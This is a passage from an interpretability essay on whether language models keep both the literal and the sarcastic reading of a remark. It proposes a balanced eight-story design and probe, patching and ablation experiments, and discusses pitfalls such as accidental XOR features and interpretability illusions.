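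In GPT-2 Medium, the effect was about half as large for everyday metaphors from a corpus as for vivid ones the researchers wrote (0.17 against 0.34 standard deviations). They connect this difference with Giora's graded salience hypothesis, which holds that a stored meaning takes less processing than a new one. The result is suggestive, but corpus sentences are also messier than handmade ones, and that alone could shrink the effect. The measurements are also only correlational, so nobody knows whether the mixed rhythm has any effect.

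### What Ann's remark could share with an idiom

Early retrieval probably doesn't carry over to sarcasm. Llama can retrieve "die" in its first layers because its weights store the pairing of "kick" with "bucket", which is the same in every story. For Ann's remark, the model has to represent the cancelled train as bad news for her, bring that information to her sentence, and compare it with her praise. "Great" and "cancelled" are not a fixed pair, and another sarcastic remark may pair "lovely" with "flooded". If a single head compares words with events, it would have to match them on something general, such as good against bad. An experimenter who looked for sarcasm only in layers 0 to 3, because idioms are found there, could easily miss it.

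Late correction by context is a better candidate. In the farmer's story, the model starts with a default reading and revises it when the context contradicts it, and it may do the same with Ann's praise. Correction is harder in her case because the context has to produce a reading that contradicts her words. An idiom already has two readings, and the context only has to favor the one that its words support.

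I think the parallel routes are the most likely to carry over to sarcasm, because they depend on little that is specific to idioms. Later tokens can always attend both to the original words and to whatever the model has computed at the next word or the full stop. The model could use the original words to answer a question about Ann's wording, and the later computation to answer one about her mood. But if the direct route carries only words, finding it for sarcasm would not rule out the direct-reading hypothesis, under which the word "great" also remains available.

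Idioms differ from sarcasm in two further ways. First, the literal meaning of "kick the bucket" adds nothing to the news that somebody has died, yet the model seems to keep it available. On Giora's account, sarcasm does need its literal evaluation, which makes it more plausible that a model would keep it. Second, however, "die" and "kick a container" aren't opposites, so the idiom studies can't show how a model handles two readings that would cancel along a single sentiment direction.

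In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested models on idioms from six languages and concluded that the models combine memory with context and reasoning, especially when an idiom's words give some clue to its meaning. It is therefore better to think of stored and inferred meanings as two ends of a scale.

### "Yeah, right"

Stock sarcastic phrases fall somewhere between idioms and newly made sarcasm. Suppose someone says that the meeting will finish by five, and Ann replies, "Yeah, right." Her words express agreement, but the phrase so often expresses disbelief that a model could store that sense as it stores "die" for "kick the bucket". "Thanks a lot" and "big deal" are similar. Giora and Fein's word-decision results suggest that people store the sarcastic sense of "Very funny" this way.

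The lookup gives a model only part of the sarcastic meaning. "Kick the bucket" has a complete stored meaning, but "yeah, right" conveys only disbelief, and the model must still work out what Ann doesn't believe. One guess, if the analogy holds, is that early layers retrieve the disbelief and later layers attach it to the meeting. Ablating the early layers at "yeah, right" should then damage the sarcastic reading, while the same ablation at "What a great start to the holiday" should damage that sentence's sarcastic reading much less.

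A stored sarcastic sense would also make literal uses of a phrase easier to misread. Ann might say "Yeah, right" to a driver who asks whether to turn right at the lights, and mean it literally. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a similar problem with idioms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest tendency to read an idiom figuratively when there was no context, and got only 51% of the literal uses right. Mixtral, which had almost no such tendency, got 64%. The comparison covers only a handful of models that differ in many other ways, but the result is what one would expect if a strong default is hard for context to override.

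If models do look up stock phrases and infer the sarcasm in fresh remarks, a study that averaged over both would describe neither.

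## What experiment would show whether the two meanings are kept separate?

Ann's two original stories can't settle the question, because sarcasm, displeasure and bad news always occur together in them. A better experiment would vary her words, the news and her attitude independently.

### Eight versions of Ann's story

Let W, for words, be the literal evaluation of Ann's remark, and let A, for attitude, be the intended one. Each is +1 for good and −1 for bad. Sarcasm is then

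S = −W × A,

which is +1 when the words and the attitude have opposite signs and −1 when they agree. (The earlier formula, I = L × S, gave sarcasm the value −1. Here a higher S means sarcasm, which is easier to follow when a probe is measuring it.)

The simplest way to separate Ann's attitude from the news is to let her dread some of her holidays. A cancelled train annoys her if she is looking forward to the trip, but delights her if she is dreading two weeks with her cousins. Let D be +1 when she is looking forward to the holiday and −1 when she is dreading it, and let E be +1 when the train runs and −1 when the railway cancels it. Her attitude is then A = D × E. Someone who dreads a holiday may still enjoy first class, so we replace the free upgrade with the news that her train will run despite a strike.

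| Story | Holiday (D) | Train (E) | "What a … start to the holiday" (W) | A | S | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Looking forward | Runs | great | +1 | −1 | Sincere praise |
| 2 | Looking forward | Runs | terrible | +1 | +1 | Teasing praise |
| 3 | Looking forward | Cancelled | great | −1 | +1 | Sarcastic complaint |
| 4 | Looking forward | Cancelled | terrible | −1 | −1 | Sincere complaint |
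| 5 | Dreading | Runs | great | −1 | +1 | Sarcastic complaint |
| 6 | Dreading | Runs | terrible | −1 | −1 | Sincere complaint |
| 7 | Dreading | Cancelled | great | +1 | −1 | Sincere relief |
| 8 | Dreading | Cancelled | terrible | +1 | +1 | Ironic glee |

No single phrase predicts Ann's attitude in this set, because "cancelled", "dreading" and "great" each appear in as many stories where she is pleased as where she is displeased. A program that only adds up scores for such phrases can get at most six of the eight stories right, whether it is predicting A or S. A model that treats any praise after a misfortune as sarcasm will mislabel story 7 and miss the sarcasm in story 5.

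Stories 2 and 8 are the hardest to write, because people seldom use negative words ironically. It may help to give Ann something to echo by including the same line in every story, in which her sister predicts a great start and her brother a terrible one. Human readers should judge both the wording and Ann's attitude, and the researchers should keep only the stories on which most readers agree. The model must answer correctly in all eight versions, because otherwise there is no understanding to explain.

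The set needs hundreds of situations, such as holidays, birthdays, job interviews and house moves, preferably written by people. Researchers can then find a direction using some of the situations and test it on the rest.

### What a probe can read from two evaluations

Any two of W, A and S determine the third. Since W × W = 1, multiplying both sides of S = −W × A by W gives A = −W × S. Similarly, W = −A × S. A model that stores any two therefore has enough information to compute the third, but a linear probe may be unable to extract that third value.

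Suppose that the vector at the full stop after Ann's remark is

x = b + W**w** + A**a**,

where b is the same in every story and **w** and **a** are the directions for the two evaluations. A linear probe can only turn this into a score of the form c + αW + βA. To detect sarcasm, it needs positive scores for both sarcastic combinations and negative scores for both sincere ones:

- The sarcastic scores are c + α − β and c − α + β, which add up to 2c.
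- The sincere scores are c + α + β and c − α − β, which also add up to 2c.

The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. By the same argument, a linear probe can't read A under tagging, where the vector carries only W and S.

### A readable feature may be an unused one

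An experiment in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) suggests that a probe detecting S with 95% accuracy would not prove that the model computes a sarcasm signal and uses it. Marks gave Llama-2-13B true and false statements about where cities are, some of them containing "not". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". This combination is an XOR, which has the same form as S, and the model had no obvious use for it.

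Shuffling the model's weights lowered the probe's accuracy to about 75%, the level it could reach without the combination, so the result depended on something the model had learned. One commenter on Marks's post plausibly suggests that the model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that the probe may detect this difference. It is unclear how general the finding is. Another commenter combined the name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got no more than 75% on the combination, though this was a preliminary attempt with a different model.

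A model that stores and uses only W and A could thus still contain a readable S by accident. To check for this, researchers could use control tasks, training the same kind of probe on labels that shouldn't matter. For example, they could give Ann a red suitcase in half the stories and a blue one in the other half, balanced across all eight versions, and train a probe to detect W × C, where C is +1 for red and −1 for blue. If this probe does as well as the probe for S, a readable S is no evidence of a sarcasm signal. If the probe for S reaches 97% and the suitcase probe 76% (both numbers are invented), the model has probably done something to combine Ann's words with her attitude that it didn't do with the color of her suitcase.

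A second control task checks for memorisation. The researchers toss a coin for each situation to choose the label for all its stories, so the holiday stories might all get one label and the birthday stories the other. A probe that learns these labels can recognise situations, so its success with A means little until it also succeeds on situations outside its training data.

Because S may be accidental, it is also risky to train a probe for Ann's attitude only on positively worded remarks. Suppose the model has equally strong, perpendicular directions for A and S. When W is +1, S is always −A, so the probe can use both directions and learns to measure A − S. On new remarks with positive words, this equals 2A, which tracks A perfectly. But when Ann says "terrible", S equals A and the probe's output is zero. In practice, probes often transfer better than this, perhaps because accidental combinations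 are weaker than the features they combine. Training on all eight versions avoids the problem.

The stories also need remarks that are literally positive but contain a prominent negative word, such as "Not a bad start to the holiday", and remarks with the reverse pattern, such as "Hardly a great start to the holiday". Without them, a probe for W might detect only the presence of positive or negative words.

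### Two questions after one sentence

After each story, the model gets one of two questions:

- "Taken literally, do Ann's words call the start of the holiday good or bad?"
- "Does Ann herself think the start of the holiday is good or bad?"

The two questions have different right answers whenever Ann is sarcastic. Both offer the same answer choices, so a direction that only makes the model more likely to output "good" would shift its answers to both questions. A direction that represents Ann's attitude should shift only the answer about her.

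Because of causal attention, the vectors at the story's tokens are the same whichever question follows. If they contain both evaluations, the model stored both before processing the question. If one is missing, the model must compute it later, when it can still attend to Ann's words and the news about the train.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by blocking attention so that the question and answer can attend to the full stop after Ann's remark but to nothing before it. If the model still answers both questions correctly, its representation of the full stop must contain enough information for both. If it answers only the question about Ann's feelings correctly, it normally attends to her words to answer the literal question, as direct reading and replacement predict. If it answers only the literal question correctly, it probably works out Ann's attitude after reading the question.

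The full stop might carry only the separate facts that the railway cancelled the train and that Ann was dreading the trip, and the model could multiply D by E after it read the question. A linear probe at the full stop should then get no more than 75% on A, unless a combination of the two happens to be readable there. Blocking so much attention is also unusual and may confuse the model, so the researchers should also block attention to an equally long but irrelevant passage for comparison. Since models sometimes collect sentiment at punctuation and sometimes elsewhere, the researchers should repeat the test with other tokens left visible, such as the closing quotation mark.

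### Moving Ann's attitude between stories

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what the probes find. In story 3, Ann is looking forward to her holiday, and in story 7, she is dreading it. In both, the railway cancels the train and she says the same words. The stories differ only in her attitude to the holiday and therefore to the cancellation.

The researchers run the model on story 3, insert the vector from the full stop of story 7, and ask how Ann feels. To measure the effect, they can use the log-odds of the answer:

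m = log P("good") − log P("bad").

Suppose that m is −4 for story 3 and +6 for story 7, and that it rises to +2 in the patched run (all three numbers are invented). The recovery fraction is the share of the difference between the two stories that the patch restores:

recovery = (m_patched − m_story 3) / (m_story 7 − m_story 3) = (2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.6.

A recovery fraction of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 would mean that the model answered as if it had read story 7. A value of 0.6 would mean that the full stop carries much of the information the model uses to judge Ann's feelings, but that other tokens matter too. The patch should not affect the answer to the literal question, since Ann's words are the same in both stories. For that question, the denominator of the recovery fraction is close to zero, so the researchers would instead report how far m moves.

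A useful check is to patch between two stories in which Ann has the same attitude. She is pleased in story 1, where she looks forward to the holiday and the train runs, and in story 7, where she dreads the holiday and the railway cancels the train. If the vector at the full stop carries her attitude, the model should still describe her as pleased after that vector is moved from story 1 to story 7. If it carries only the news, the patched model will combine "the train runs" with her earlier dread and describe her as displeased.

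But whole-vector patches can't distinguish coexistence from tagging. Suppose the researchers patch from story 4, "What a terrible start", into story 3, "What a great start". Ann is displeased in both. Under coexistence, the patch changes W but not A. Under tagging, it changes both W and S, and the two changes cancel in A = −W × S. Under both hypotheses, the answer about the literal meaning changes and the answer about Ann's feelings doesn't. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researchers have to change one quantity at a time.

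### Removing one evaluation at a time

To find a candidate direction for W, the researchers subtract the average vector for negative remarks from the average for positive ones. Her attitude, the train and the dread cancel out because the balanced design makes them equally common in both groups. The same method gives candidate directions for A and S.

To ablate a direction, they replace each story's value along it with the average over all stories. Setting the value to zero would be cruder, because zero may be far from anything the model normally computes. They then ask both questions, with attention to the earlier text blocked so that the model can't simply recover the literal meaning by rereading. The hypotheses predict the following:

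| Hypothesis | Readable at the end of Ann's sentence | Effect of removing W | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | W and A | Only the literal answer suffers | Only the answer about her feelings suffers | Little or none |
| Replacement | W in early layers, A in late ones | Early removal harms the answer about her feelings; late removal does little | The answer about her feelings suffers | Little or none |
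| Tagging | W and S | Both answers suffer | No A to remove | Only the answer about her feelings suffers |
| Direct reading | A | No W to remove | The answer about her feelings suffers | Little or none |
| Shortcut | A cue that resembles S | The literal answer may suffer | No A to remove | The answer about her feelings may suffer, but it was already wrong when she dreaded the holiday |

Under replacement and direct reading, the model should fail the literal question even before any ablation, because it can't reread the sentence.

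The most convincing evidence that the two meanings coexist would be that removing W harms only the literal answer and removing A harms only the answer about Ann's feelings. Either result alone could have another explanation. For example, judging her feelings may be harder than judging her words, so almost any damage to the model might affect that answer first. But difficulty can't explain why removing W harms the easier answer and spares the harder one.

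Tagging can also produce half of this pattern, since removing S harms the answer about Ann's feelings but not the literal one. Removing W distinguishes tagging from coexistence, because under tagging both answers depend on W. Reversing the sign of W distinguishes them more clearly, because it should switch both answers between "good" and "bad" under tagging but only the literal answer under coexistence.

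The directions for W and A may not be perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing one also removes 36% of the squared length of the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing only the part of each direction that is perpendicular to the other, and by comparing the resulting damage with the damage from removing random directions.

If the two evaluations share a single sentiment direction but sit at different tokens, removing that direction everywhere would harm both answers and make the evaluations look inseparable, so the researchers would need to remove it at one token at a time. Path patching can then show which route each answer depends on. In idioms, the figurative reading passes mostly through the next word, while the literal reading comes mostly from the phrase directly. In the Ann example, the researchers could replace only the signal from the full stop to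 the answer, then only the signal from "great" to the answer, and compare the effects on the two questions. They would also need the "Hardly a great start" stories, because a direct route from "great" may carry only the meaning of that word, not the literal meaning of the whole remark.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Unlike a probe, patching a direction tests whether changing it affects the model's answer. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the answer even along a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

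For example, suppose the vector has only two numbers. The first records how Ann feels, but no later part of the model reads it. A positive second number would make the model answer that she is pleased, but the second number is zero in every story. The vector is therefore (−1, 0) when she is displeased and (1, 0) when she is pleased.

Now patch the displeased story along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors have positions −1/√2 and 1/√2 along v, a difference of √2. The patch adds that difference times v:

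(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, so the model now answers that Ann is pleased. Neither original story used that number, so the patch has activated a dormant pathway. A researcher could easily mistake v for the model's direction for Ann's attitude. An automatic search for the direction that changes the answer most would pick this diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in the task of predicting which name comes next, as in the sentence about Tom and Lucy. An automatic search identified a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common inside MLPs, and that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

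In the toy example, the difference between averages gives a safer direction, (1, 0). Patching along it correctly has no effect, because no later part of the model uses the first number. For a real MLP, the researchers can also remove any part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, then check whether patching along the rest still changes the answer. Another warning sign is that patching along a direction has a large effect while patching the whole component has almost none.

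### Backup components and approximate searches

Ablation can also make A seem unnecessary when the model does use it. If A is removed at the full stop, a later head may recompute it from the story, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when other heads are removed. To check for this, the researchers can run the probe for A on later layers after the ablation. If A reappears, they should hold its value fixed at every later layer and token and ask the model the question again.

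Searching for the heads involved brings a practical problem. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one at ten tokens would take 10,240 separate patches for every pair of stories. Researchers often use a fast approximation called attribution patching. It computes the gradient g, which is how quickly the answer score changes when an activation starts to move, and multiplies it by the full change δ that a patch would make. The estimate is accurate if the score changes along a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curve:

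true effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H describes how the gradient itself changes. If the estimate g · δ is +0.5 and the curvature term is −0.7 (again, invented numbers), the corrected effect is −0.2. A head that seemed to support the right answer turns out to oppose it slightly.

Most of this error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so correcting for the curvature of the patched component alone doesn't help. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the component's curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature from the rest of the network, and the local correction gave errors of more than 750%. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate, or 1.4 in the example. They recommend estimating every head's effect quickly, then correcting the estimates with high scores. Computing the correction takes about three times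 as long as computing a single gradient. A version that splits the patch into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Such errors may be especially common in research on sarcasm, because a model has to combine Ann's words or feelings with other information, and a product such as W × S isn't linear. It would be sensible to run real patches on every shortlisted head and on a random sample of the rest.

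The researchers would then have to choose between candidate circuits. The usual measure is faithfulness, or how well a circuit preserves the model's output when they replace the signals from everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-sized circuits that four automatic methods found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse than the other at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

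The replacement signals seem to be part of the cause, because they give the remaining components inputs that those components wouldn't normally receive. In a task about comparing years, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, but 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues judged the "better" circuit by its answers under replacements from other prompts, so the problem affects their standard too. A proposed sarcasm circuit should therefore answer both questions as the full model does, on new situations, whether the replacements are averages or come from other stories.

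### Looking for words that the model could say

All these experiments begin with directions that the researchers choose. Researchers could instead look at which concepts the model is ready to put into words at the end of Ann's remark. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models.

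For each layer, the lens measures how a small change to a vector at that layer would affect the model's final vectors at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. If h is the vector at Ann's full stop, the lens treats Jh as the last layer's output and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking these scores gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could express in many contexts, not just the next word in this one.

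The lens can find concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

For Ann's sarcastic remark, a list containing both "praise" and "annoyed" would suggest that the two meanings coexist. The researchers could then swap "annoyed" for "pleased" and ask both questions, and do the same with "praise" and "criticism". If each swap changed only the matching answer, the results would show the same two-way pattern as in the ablation test, but with directions not trained on sarcasm.

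The swaps are needed because finding a word in the lens doesn't show that Claude's answer depends on it. In one experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whenever Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous writer in the passage's language, Claude named Gabriel García Márquez, but after "Spanish" was swapped for "French", it named Victor Hugo. When Claude had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so that task didn't depend on the concept, even though the concept was present there too.

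A list without both readings would be weak evidence against coexistence, because a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it before the passage to predict the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the lens showed no word such as "adjective" at any position. When they asked beforehand for the part of speech instead, related words appeared at three positions. A variation on Ann's test could likewise put the question before the story. If "sarcastic" or "annoyed" appears on her words only when the question requires it, the model probably converts its reading into a verbalizable form on request. That result would resemble tagging, but it wouldn't show that the model computes her attitude only when the question requires it.

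Evaluations may not need this verbalizable form. Claude remained about as good at classifying sentiment when the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words it was about to output. These directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations. To check whether the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues split representations of unspoken concepts, such as a country that the prompt only implied, into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of the answers, but only 6% when they held the readable part fixed at every layer and token. Holding representations fixed in this way would also help in Ann's case, where the model may rebuild her attitude elsewhere after one copy is removed.

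In another experiment, they blended the input vectors for two country names. The activations in early layers reflected the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled close to one country or the other. This result doesn't rule out finding both readings of Ann's remark at once, because her words can praise the start of the holiday while she is annoyed about it.

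The lens also produces only a list of single tokens and doesn't show how they relate. "Great" and "annoyed" could mean that the model represents praise from someone who is annoyed, or only that it has processed the word "great" and the information about the train. The list doesn't identify who is annoyed, either. When a user mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared in the chat-trained Claude while it was still reading the message, and they were weaker in the version without chat training. At Ann's full stop, "frustrating" might therefore belong to the sympathetic reply that the chatbot is preparing. Comparing the two versions would help, and so would story 7, where the railway has cancelled the train and Ann couldn't be happier.
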